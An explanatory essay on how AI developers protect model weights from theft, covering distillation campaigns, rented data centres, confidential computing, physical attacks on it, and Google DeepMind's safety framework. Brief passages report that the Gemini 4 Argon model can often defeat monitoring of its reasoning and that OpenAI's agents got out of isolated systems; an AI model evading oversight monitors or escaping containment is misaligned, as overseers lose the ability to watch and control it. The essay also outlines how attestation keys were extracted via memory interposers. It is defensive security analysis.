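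Anthropic has begun testing this kind of check on its own live traffic. Its October roadmap reports a prototype that verifies that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic has also begun to sign all of its internal token traffic cryptographically so that it can detect later changes, and has already found one very rare and harmless fault this way. It does not say what share of traffic the prototype checks or how small a leak the prototype could detect.

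### Drives and copies outside the limits

Network limits don't stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out of the building. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker can't use one. How realistic that assumption is depends largely on who can physically reach the servers.

Egress limits also protect weights only in the places where the developer applies them. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker might steal a backup instead. Other companies may hold copies too. Anthropic, for example, also offers its main models through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It requires such partners to have equivalent security, and its list of examples includes access approvals and audit logs but not egress limits. The partners may well have egress limits anyway.

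### Distillation through ordinary answers

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong "teacher" model, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Developers legitimately do this with their own models, usually to make a smaller and cheaper version. Doing it to a competitor's model without permission is contentious.

Copying a model through distillation yields less than stealing its weights, but it doesn't require a break-in. Brown and colleagues say the imitation is typically much weaker than the teacher model. The copier also needs a model of their own and the computing power to train it.

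In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. Anthropic said they had conducted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). In June, it told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026).

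In September, Anthropic made much larger allegations, saying it had disrupted campaigns by seven laboratories based in China since its first disclosure. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice.

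According to Anthropic, Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. Alibaba then allegedly used the responses to train its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

These are one company's claims about its competitors, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story, included no reply from the accused companies. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment on the June allegation. It quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime,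 who said that distillation was a widely used technique and that the accusation was meant to hold back China's progress.

Tian is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the claim about fake accounts. Other American developers have made similar complaints. Just Security reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek employees of getting around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers, and that Google documented attempts to extract abilities from its Gemini models. All three companies have a commercial interest in the dispute, but their separate reports make it more likely that the practice is real.

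Egress limits offer almost no protection against distillation. If each of the 3 million exchanges on the busiest day had produced a 1,000-token answer, the answers would have totaled 12 gigabytes, or 0.3% of the traffic of the illustrative service above. Checks on the answers would find nothing wrong, because the server would be working as intended.

Google's controls on staff and software don't help much against distillation, in which a customer uses a model's outputs to train a copy. The developer has to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, verify who its customers are and hide the model's detailed reasoning. It can also restrict access to its best models. Anthropic reported no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public, but a company that withholds its best model from most customers gives up much of the income from it.

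## Rented data centres and hardware the developer does not own

Caps on network traffic do little to stop a technician who can open the server. Google designs its own servers and controls who has physical access to them. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent theirs, and some of the companies they rent from are also competitors, so control over hardware is probably the hardest part of Google's security model for them to copy.

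### What Google gains by designing its own servers

Google has long said that it designs its own server boards, network equipment and some of its chips, and that it vets its parts suppliers. Only a small fraction of its staff may enter its data centres, which have biometric checks, cameras and vehicle barriers. When it places servers in another company's building, it adds its own physical controls.

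Google's control over its own hardware means fewer outsiders can tamper with a machine. It also lets Google fix flaws in a server's lowest-level software without waiting for a supplier. Most importantly, Google can connect the hardware to its other security controls, such as the startup check that its production lockdown relies on.

All of this is expensive, but Google can spread the cost over a very large number of servers. A company that rents its machines by the month does not own their circuit boards and so cannot redesign them.

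### How Titan starts a server

Before a server loads its operating system, it runs a small program called firmware. Someone who alters the firmware controls everything that starts after it, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the alteration. Google built the Titan chip to catch this. It described the process in 2017:

1. **Titan checks itself.** When the server gets power, Titan starts before the main processor. It runs code that the factory fixed permanently into the chip, tests its own memory, and verifies the signature on the rest of its software.
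2. **Titan checks the server's firmware.** It holds the rest of the machine in reset, so that nothing else can run, while it verifies Google's signature on the firmware.
3. **The server starts.** If the signature is valid, Titan releases the machine. Google calls this "first-instruction integrity", because it covers even the first instruction that the main processor runs. Signatures also cover the later stages, including the core of the operating system.
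4. **The machine proves its identity.** Each Titan chip has a unique secret from the factory, and Google keeps a matching record in a registry. The chip uses the secret to request a certificate, which Google issues only after checking the registry. The chip's keys also depend on the software it runs, so a chip with altered software can't pose as a sound one.

Titan does not protect against a zero-day in a program that starts after boot, or against someone who reads the memory of a running server. It also depends on Google guarding its signing keys, since malicious firmware signed with them would pass every check.

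Other companies don't have to design their own equivalent of Titan. Google and its partners launched an open design, OpenTitan, in 2019, and Amazon's cloud servers have comparable hardware called Nitro. But a developer that rents servers can't install its own chip in them. It has to rely on the owner's chip, and usually on the owner's assurance that the check took place.

### Whose machines hold the weights

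Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a list of the places that hold its weights. But a model can run only where its weights are, so contracts for computing power are a good guide to who has the weights or soon will.

Anthropic's contracts are unusually well documented because the company filed a prospectus in 2026 to sell shares to the public. The largest appear in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026):

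| Supplier | What Anthropic rents | Amount | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's AI chips, called TPUs, on five-year leases | About $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceX's AI business | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, including Amazon's Trainium chips | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
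| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $44.9 billion | Only after a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | About $41.3 billion | In limited cases, such as missed delivery |

Suppliers have not yet delivered much of this capacity. Anthropic already uses machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and its own software spreads work across their different chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Google's part is larger than its own row shows, because the Broadcom leases are for Google's chips too.

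Anthropic's rented machines probably hold unreleased models as well as the ones it sells. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least two-thirds of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use rather than to serving customers.

Several of these data-centre owners also develop rival models. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the company gave Anthropic capacity at its Colossus and Colossus II sites while training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, suppliers, distributors and competitors, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. The warning concerns prices and access to computing power rather than theft.

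Anthropic could not easily take its weights off these clouds. Sales through Amazon and Google brought in 47% of its revenue in 2025, as Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported.

The evidence on OpenAI is thinner because its filing is still confidential. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, describes Microsoft as both OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power and one of its investors. In 2025, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, disclosed contracts with OpenAI worth up to $22.4 billion. OpenAI also expects to share the cost of Stargate, its $500 billion building programme, with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both have to rely on others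 for computing power, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit to build their own.

### What a tenant gets from the landlord

A company that rents TPUs in Google's cloud gets some of the protections Google built after Aurora, including the guarded buildings, the custom servers and Titan's startup check. It also benefits indirectly from the rules Google imposes on its own staff. If a Google engineer can't change production software alone, they can't quietly weaken the software that keeps customers apart.

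Google sells versions of its access controls and deployment checks that a tenant can apply to its own staff and code, but the tenant has to switch them on and write the rules. A server can pass all of Google's checks and still run a tenant's badly written program with the weights in memory.

A contract can add further protection. Google Cloud offers customers logs of when its staff access their data and, for some services, the right to approve that access first. Customers can also keep their encryption keys outside the cloud, and outside auditors test the provider's controls. These measures are useful against a curious administrator but less reliable against the people who run the logging system, for the same reason that a developer's own administrators are hard to guard against.

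Contracts are also more useful for assigning blame than for preventing a theft, since damages can't bring back stolen weights. Anthropic can leave most of its biggest contracts only after a serious breach by the supplier. Counting a serious security failure as such a breach would be sensible, but outsiders don't know whether the contracts do.

A developer that rents hardware has to trust the technicians who repair the machines, the administrators of the cloud's control software, and the executives who could give orders to both. Confidential computing is meant to remove the need for most of that trust.

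### How confidential computing works

Encrypting the weights on a disk is easy, but a chip cannot run a model while its weights are encrypted. Normally the weights therefore sit unencrypted in the server's memory, where someone with full control of the machine can copy them. Confidential computing tries to close that gap:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the data centre. The key stays in a key service that the developer controls.
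2. The server's processor creates a protected area and loads a program into it. The processor also computes a cryptographic fingerprint of that program.
3. The key service sends a fresh random number. The processor puts the number and the fingerprint in a report, and signs the report with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have. This step is called attestation.
4. The key service checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the random number is the one it just sent, and that the fingerprint matches a program the developer has approved.
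5. If everything matches, the service sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area can read.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area. The processor encrypts anything it writes to the server's ordinary memory.

AI models mostly run on graphics chips or similar accelerators, not on the main processor. The accelerator must therefore be verified in the same way and set up an encrypted connection to the protected area.

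If all of this works, an administrator can shut the server down but can't read the weights on it. Someone who steals the disks gets only encrypted files. This protects the tenant better than Titan's check, because the tenant can itself verify the proof and withhold the key if the proof is wrong.

The tenant now has to trust the chip's maker instead of the landlord. This improves the tenant's security when the server has an Intel or AMD processor and an Nvidia accelerator. It helps less with TPUs or Trainium, because the landlords, Google and Amazon, design those chips and would be vouching for their own hardware. Anthropic uses chips from four designers, so it also has to work out how much each designer's hardware can prove.

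Like Google's deployment checks, confidential computing does not protect against a flaw in the approved program. The list of approved fingerprints also needs protection, because an insider who could add one could have the key sent to their own program. Two people should have to approve any change to the list.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to the machine. Battering RAM came from a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, and WireTap and TEE.fail came from researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with an older type of memory, and TEE.fail worked on servers with the current type.

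In all three attacks, the attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts what it stores there but, for speed, always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. An attacker who can watch or manipulate the traffic can exploit this repetition. The equipment costs about $50 for Battering RAM and under $1,000 for TEE.fail.

TEE.fail is the most worrying for model weights because it recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign their reports. An attacker with such a key can fake step 3, and a key service would then release the weights to a machine with no protection. TEE.fail also showed that forged reports could undermine the protection on Nvidia's accelerators, although it did not break into the accelerator itself.

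Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products stop physical attacks of this kind, and Nvidia took the same position. That is a fair description of the products, but tenants buy confidential computing largely to avoid relying on the people in the building, and without protection against physical attacks they still have to rely on them.

These attacks still require skill, time and physical access to the right server. Most data-centre technicians could not carry one out, and cameras or a rule against working alone would raise the risk of getting caught. The attacks would be much easier for a state that had recruited a technician, or for a landlord whose senior management had ordered them.

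### OpenAI's six proposals of May 2024

OpenAI saw much of this coming. In OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), it pointed out that weights are harder to protect than some other valuable secrets because they have to be online. The master keys behind the web's security certificates can stay offline permanently, but a model in a vault can't answer customers. OpenAI proposed six measures, some of which existed only in early form. More than two years later, the picture is mixed:

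| Proposal | What OpenAI wanted | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing for AI chips | Weights that only authorised chips can decrypt | Nvidia sells suitable chips; how widely OpenAI uses them is not public |
| Isolation | Sensitive systems that work offline, and no access for unauthorised cloud staff | OpenAI keeps internal systems offline by default, but its agents got out in July 2026 |
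| Data-centre security | Two-person rules, bans on carrying storage devices in or out, research into remote "kill switches" | The ordinary measures are well established; it is unclear whether any site has a kill switch |
| Audits designed for AI | Security standards that infrastructure providers must meet | The Cloud Security Alliance and the US standards agency NIST have published AI guidance, but no audit certifies protection of weights against states |
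| AI for cyber defence | Models that help security staff find and handle threats | In regular use at OpenAI |
| Resilience and research | Overlapping controls, and research into how to defeat them | Research continues, and the 2025 attacks are a good example; outsiders can't check how well OpenAI's controls overlap |

The fifth proposal has advanced furthest, and OpenAI could carry it out without the companies that own its rented data centres. The proposals that depend on chipmakers and cloud companies have moved more slowly or are harder to verify. OpenAI had warned that confidential computing for AI chips was immature and that its success was "far from given". It had also warned that the versions for ordinary processors had already had vulnerabilities, and the attacks of 2025 showed that its caution was justified.

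### Does Anthropic's standard cover the landlord's staff?

In November 2025, on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its models, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accused Anthropic of probably breaking its own security policy. His argument has four premises:

1. The policy promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams", and did not exempt those at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
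2. Those companies' ordinary data centres hold Claude's weights. Habryka inferred this from the many regions in which their clouds offer the model.
3. If a senior executive approved it, an espionage team at one of them would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. One critic replied that it would be a felony and that the consequences of getting caught would far outweigh the value of the weights. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests for less gain. His main complaint rested on the policy's promise to withstand certain attackers, whether or not they had much reason to attack.

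Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections everywhere it deploys its models, including on cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 policy change dealt with the objection. That change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers. A colleague of Clinton's also wrote that the scenario was out of scope, and argued that "insider" naturally covers anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them.

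The policy's text does not clearly settle this. Its list of attackers includes "internal employees", which suggests that insiders are Anthropic's own staff. But it defines a sophisticated insider as one who has, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Many people at a cloud company may have access to such systems without permission to read the weights. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. The policy also required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out the partner's staff altogether.

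Habryka's reading fits the policy's wording better, and I think most outsiders would agree, but Clinton's colleague explained that by "sophisticated insiders" he had meant people authorised to access the weights. He did not know why the policy used the wider phrase. On that view, cloud staff who can reach the machines but are not authorised to read the weights are in scope, and his impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them. He was not certain of this, and he promised to push for clearer wording.

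That leaves a factual question about premise 4. Another commenter cited Amazon's Nitro system, which has no mechanism for any employee, however senior, to reach a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The review is strong evidence that an executive couldn't walk up to a server and log in, but weaker evidence that a team with tools and time couldn't reach the data, because the attacks of 2025 didn't involve logging in. Habryka also cited a paper in which Anthropic set out what data centres would need to resist physical attack, and took it as a sign that they don't yet meet those requirements. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a company can recommend measures that some of its suppliers already use.

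Anthropic has since replaced the disputed policy with a third version, which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update yet. Rewording the policy can't change what a technician at a cloud company is able to do.

### Whether building new sites changes this

Anthropic is moving away from relying only on the big cloud providers. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres with the British company Fluidstack, its first large project outside those providers (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US*, 2025). *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus includes plans for its own data centres.

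Under a strategy it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases computing capacity while other companies provide the property and power and operate the sites, UA.News reported. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

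Even so, a dedicated site could be safer. No other customer's programs would run on the machines, and the operator need not be a rival AI developer. Anthropic could also ask for terms that a big cloud provider would be unlikely to grant one tenant, such as its own cameras and guards and a veto over who enters the server rooms. It has to negotiate these terms before construction, because adding the measures later would be slow and expensive.

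New data-centre operators lack Google's and Amazon's many years of experience in protecting such sites. Anthropic has signed dozens of contracts, some with data-centre startups and former cryptocurrency miners, and has considered deals for very small amounts of capacity, according to The Indian Express. If it put its best models at all of these sites, a thief could target the least secure one. It could instead keep those models at a few well-guarded sites and use the rest for less sensitive work, though the shortage of computing power will make this hard to sustain.

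A developer that moves into a new data centre still relies on outside chip manufacturers. NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic's prospectus lists its dependence on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as a significant vulnerability, though mainly because of possible supply interruptions. Google also depends on outside chip factories.

Thiergart thinks there is no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so developers will need other controls to compensate for parts they can't fully trust. She also argues that SL5, the top level, differs from the lower levels in requiring AI developers, the big cloud companies and the US government to work together. On that view, even a developer that owned all its data centres could not reach SL5 alone.

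## What Google DeepMind inherits from Google

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, doesn't have to trust outside infrastructure providers as much as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It is part of Google, which designs its own chips, owns data centres and has spent years refining the controls it built after Aurora. If Google's security model can protect any developer's weights, it should protect Gemini's.

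Google has published a lot about its company-wide controls but very little about who can open a Gemini weight file. Outsiders therefore infer much of what they believe about DeepMind's security from Google's company-wide rules.

### Controls that come with the company

Google requires hardware keys for all its staff and deployment checks for all its production workloads. Both very probably apply to DeepMind, because its researchers work for Google and customers reach Gemini through Google's production services. This is an inference, but Google would be unlikely to exempt one of its most valuable products.

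Google writes in *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) that it enforces the same defence practices across all business units, covering its own software, open-source code, suppliers' applications and firmware. A shared system scans software libraries before release, and a central record shows which AI model scanned each library and what it found. When Google fixes a flaw in a library that many teams use, DeepMind benefits without doing the work itself.

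*Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, by Grzelak, Olive and Pande, describes how Google's security teams have extended their work to AI. The teams scan training and testing systems for known flaws and watch for attempts to steal AI intellectual property. When threat intelligence staff learn of a new attack method, the red team, which attacks Google's own systems, tries it out. Other staff then build an automatic test for any weakness the red team finds.

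A young AI company can't easily match what Google learns from defending email, phones, a browser and a cloud service at the same time, though it can hire a red team and buy threat reports.

DeepMind also gets Google's hardware. Google trained Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced in September 2026, on its own TPU chips, according to the blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Titan's startup check and Google's guarded buildings therefore probably protected the training servers, though the use of TPUs doesn't prove that either did.

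This shows which controls exist but not how well they work. Google had extensive monitoring when Linwei Ding copied its documents but still missed most of the theft.

### Controls that DeepMind needs for its own work

A researcher who passes every company-wide check still needs permission to load a model's weights. Someone has to decide who gets that permission, who may copy the files and which machines may store them.

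Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its public policy on dangerous AI capabilities, mentions access management and tighter control over the interfaces to unreleased models' parameters. It does not specify how many people have access or whether a second person must approve each copy. DeepMind has had its own head of security and privacy, John "Four" Flynn, quoted in iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* (2025). His role suggests that DeepMind adds its own controls, but it doesn't show what they are.

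DeepMind also needs to protect checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Google notes that one model may have many of them. A checkpoint from late in training could be worth almost as much to a thief as the finished model. Grzelak and colleagues recommend a central inventory of models and datasets for similar reasons.

They also warn that in-house tools for preparing training data often lack robust security. That is a reason not to assume that everything inside Google is as well protected as Gmail. Google's published design is least thorough for machine-learning code that changes many times a day, and DeepMind probably writes more of that code than any other part of the company.

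DeepMind has also had to develop controls for its own AI agents, since Google's older systems do not predict what an agent will do with valid access. For Argon, Google built a platform that monitors agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and a dedicated team responds to alerts. Google avoids training the model directly against these monitors because the model could learn to hide the reasoning they are meant to detect.

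According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. DeepMind therefore can't rely on reading an agent's reasoning alone to protect the weights. It also needs permissions and network limits that work even when the monitor misses something.

### What Google's size makes harder

Google says it has "one of the largest attack surface areas on the planet", and Gemini has spread across much of it. Google planned to offer its Argon model in its consumer app, search and coding tools, and to businesses and developers. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google opened another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to paying developers and businesses.

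These users don't need the weights. If every product sends its requests to a few central services, a new product adds traffic but no new copy of the model. If product teams run their own copies, each copy is another target for thieves. Outsiders don't know which arrangement Google uses. Either way, the extra traffic makes it harder to set a tight cap on outgoing data.

Google's engineers also use Argon every day to fix bugs, move large bodies of code and design algorithms, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that Google planned to give its internal teams and some vetted outside defenders a version without the usual limits on hacking. An insider could misuse that version without stealing anything, and a thief might prefer it because it already lacks those limits.

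Argon's agents have worked on Google's infrastructure as well. They changed memory use across its data centres, freeing more than 300 tebibytes (about 330 terabytes). An agent that can make changes this widely could do a lot of damage if an attacker misled it. Google was more cautious with a rewrite of over 800,000 lines of code for the core of its Fuchsia operating system. Help Net Security reported that this code was still going through audits, tests and review before production.

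DeepMind benefits when Google fixes a shared system, but a serious flaw in Google's login or build system could expose DeepMind along with everything else that relies on it. A smaller developer has fewer products to connect to its models, so it may find it easier to keep the weights on a nearly separate network.

Google says it includes key internal software libraries in Gemini's training so that its agents write more secure code. Someone who stole Gemini's weights might be able to extract details of the software that protects Google. Nobody has shown this with Gemini, but the possibility is another reason to guard the weights closely.

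### Security levels in Google's framework

The current version of the Frontier Safety Framework, 3.1, dates from April 2026. Google defines several "critical capability levels", points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. It recommends a security level for each, based on RAND's scale:

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
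| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | Theft could be very damaging, but the people helped most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt, and stronger security would slow innovation |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour enough to cause severe harm (an exploratory category) | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly and society could respond |
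| Substantially accelerate AI progress, based on actual use | 3 | A thief could reach more powerful models sooner |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities |

Google added Level 2+, which extends RAND's SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include an insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response.

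Google follows the goals of RAND's security levels but not necessarily the measures in RAND's benchmarks. It could therefore reach level 3 by its own definition without having every SL3 measure in place.

Google's examples include measures to stop one person from acting alone only at level 3. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it already required two people to authorise access to weights. Google may well do the same, since it writes that its security "may commonly exceed" its recommendations, but its policy doesn't clearly call for this until a model has substantially accelerated AI research.

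The reasoning about weapons also has a gap. The people who would gain most from a stolen model may be poor hackers, but they could get the weights from a skilled criminal group that sold them or a state that leaked them.

No capability in the table is assigned level 5, the only level meant to stop a top-priority state operation. For cyber capabilities, Google accepts that states may want the model but still judges that stronger security is probably not worth the cost.

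### A recommendation that depends on other developers

Google presents these levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. It doesn't promise to meet them in every case. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, Google can accept the security risk on any of three grounds:

- The weights have the recommended protection.
- Google judges their protection adequate for another reason, for example because it matches what other developers give similar models.
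- Google decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Under the second condition, weak security at a competitor could help justify weak security at Google. Google argues that its recommendations would do little for society unless the entire field applied them, and it stresses this most for level 4.

A simple example shows why this argument has some force. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20% chance of losing its weights to thieves. The chance that at least one model gets out is

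1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If one developer cuts its own risk to 2%, the chance falls only to

1 − 0.8⁴ × 0.98 ≈ 60%.

If all five do so, it falls to

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

These percentages are invented, and the example assumes that any of the five models would satisfy the thief. If one model is clearly better than the others, its developer's security matters much more. Even if the models are equal, one company's effort helps a little and greatly reduces that company's own chance of being the victim.

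Google's exception is also risky if other developers copy it. Each could then cite the others' security as a reason not to improve its own. A policy that sets a firm minimum and allows Google to go further when others do would avoid this problem, though it would cost Google more if its competitors did nothing.

### How the framework has changed

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Version 2.0, released in February 2025, introduced recommended security levels for particular capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and added a category for harmful manipulation.

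Version 3.1 raised the recommendation for all three kinds of misuse from level 2 to level 2+. It also introduced "tracked capability levels", which cover significant but not severe risks. For these, Google doesn't name a RAND level and requires only security that it judges adequate.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment by a member of the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the higher standard, especially the attention to insiders. But it finds that the policy still relies on Google's internal judgement. Google doesn't explain when outside experts will take part, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

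According to the assessment, the document now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". The change makes sense because many of the laboratory's protections come from the rest of the company, but it does not make clearer who is responsible for the weights.

### What Google has disclosed about recent models

In 2025 Fortune reported criticism of how little Google had published about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A Google spokesperson said it would release a more complete report once per model family. That November, Google published a separate framework report for Gemini 3 Pro.

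By October 2026 Google was publishing much more, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages, according to thezvi. Google wrote that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework recommends level 2+ security for a model that reaches either critical level. Google also found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, which implies that the recommendation of level 3 security did not yet apply.

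This is evidence of how much security Google thinks Argon needs, not how much it has. The report's chapter on mitigations has five parts, which cover training, safeguards while the model runs, monitoring after launch, control of the model's actions and access for trusted users. Those subjects matter, but teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't make it harder to copy. Thezvi complained that Google kept the details of its mitigations vague to protect trade secrets.

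Google says it tests its security infrastructure by attacking it and uses the results to improve it. This is good practice. An independent tester's report on how close an attack team had come to the weights would be more informative, even if Google withheld the technical details.

### Gemini outside Google's data centres

Google planned to offer Argon only through its own products, so it can reach a very large market without giving the weights to another cloud company. Anthropic can't, because much of its revenue comes through its competitors' clouds.

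Some customers, such as governments and banks, don't want their data to leave their buildings. Since 2025 Google has offered them Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs on machines at the customer's site. Some of these installations have no connection to the internet or to Google.

The customer physically controls the machine, and Google needs to keep the customer from copying the model. This is the reverse of the usual problem with rented hardware. Google and Nvidia have promoted confidential computing as the way to prevent copying.

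The attacks of 2025 showed that someone who can open a server may be able to defeat that protection. A bank probably has little reason to try, but a foreign intelligence service might recruit one of the bank's technicians. Google could reduce the risk by sealing the machines, inspecting them regularly and choosing its customers carefully.

An installation with no outside connection is harder for Google to supervise. It can't get authorization from a key service at Google each time it starts, so it needs some way to unlock the model on site. Google also can't monitor its logs or outgoing traffic in real time. The isolation protects against remote attackers, but Google could take much longer to notice a thief inside the building.

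Phones are the hardest case because anyone can buy one and take it apart. Grzelak and colleagues recommend protecting models on users' devices with hardware-backed encryption or secure areas of the chip, but they concede that a determined, well-funded attacker can compromise both the model and the device. A developer should assume that a capable state can extract any weights it puts on millions of phones. That risk is tolerable for a small model but far too high for the developer's best one.

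If another company hosted Gemini in its cloud, Google would face the same problem as Anthropic. In all these cases, the safest choice is for Google to send out only models whose theft it could tolerate.

### Is Google better than a state at defending itself?

Some people who know Google's security from the inside think it is already better than that of many government agencies. They argue mainly that Google implements ordinary security measures well and uses them together. Many organisations require two-factor logins or restrict access in only some departments, so an attacker just needs to find a department that doesn't. Google has spent years removing such gaps.

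Supporters of this view also cite Google's decision in 2014 to make *The Interview*, a comedy about North Korea's leader, available online. Hackers linked to North Korea had attacked Sony Pictures over the film, and there were threats against cinemas that showed it, but no successful revenge attack on Google became public.

The episode is weak evidence. North Korea may not have made a serious attempt, and a successful theft could have stayed secret. Resisting one angry government is also much easier than resisting every operation that China or Russia might run against a company with so many products. Google is probably more secure than a typical ministry, but that is little evidence of how it compares with the agencies that guard a country's most important secrets.

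Sceptics could also point to Google's early policy, which in 2024 called its lowest security level the "status quo" and treated the next level up as roughly equal to RAND's level 3. Some readers concluded that Google itself was below level 3. But the policy described the lowest level as industry-standard controls, and Google may have applied them more thoroughly than most of the industry.

Some of RAND's experts held the opposing view that no company can withstand a state's top-priority operation. Google could have better security than most governments and still lose to such an attacker, so evidence that its security is better does not refute this view. On the public record, Google has a strong case that it inherited better foundations than other AI developers, but it has not shown that Gemini's weights are safe from a leading state.

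The closest thing to a public report on actual attacks is a statement Google made in February 2026. The company said it had not seen advanced persistent threat groups directly attack frontier models or generative AI products, according to *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse* (Mitchell, 2026). These groups are skilled hackers, often working for a state, who can stay hidden in a network for a long time.

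That is mildly reassuring, since Google has one of the industry's best-known threat intelligence teams. But the statement leaves out any attack Google didn't notice. It may also leave out indirect attacks, such as breaking into a supplier or an employee's account as a first step towards the weights. The statement is several months older than Argon, which may be a more attractive target than the models Google had then.

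Google saw others try to copy its models' abilities. It identified more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, and said its systems had recognised the activity in real time. Mitchell reported that private companies and researchers frequently made such attempts. Hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia also used Gemini to research targets and write phishing messages, which they could do through ordinary access without stealing the weights.

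## Whether a few years can replace a decade

Google took about eight years to move its staff onto BeyondCorp, which was only one part of its security rebuild. Anthropic published its first policy on protecting its models in September 2023, and it now thinks they could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. If it wants strong security before then, it has about three and a half years from that first policy, less than half the time Google took.

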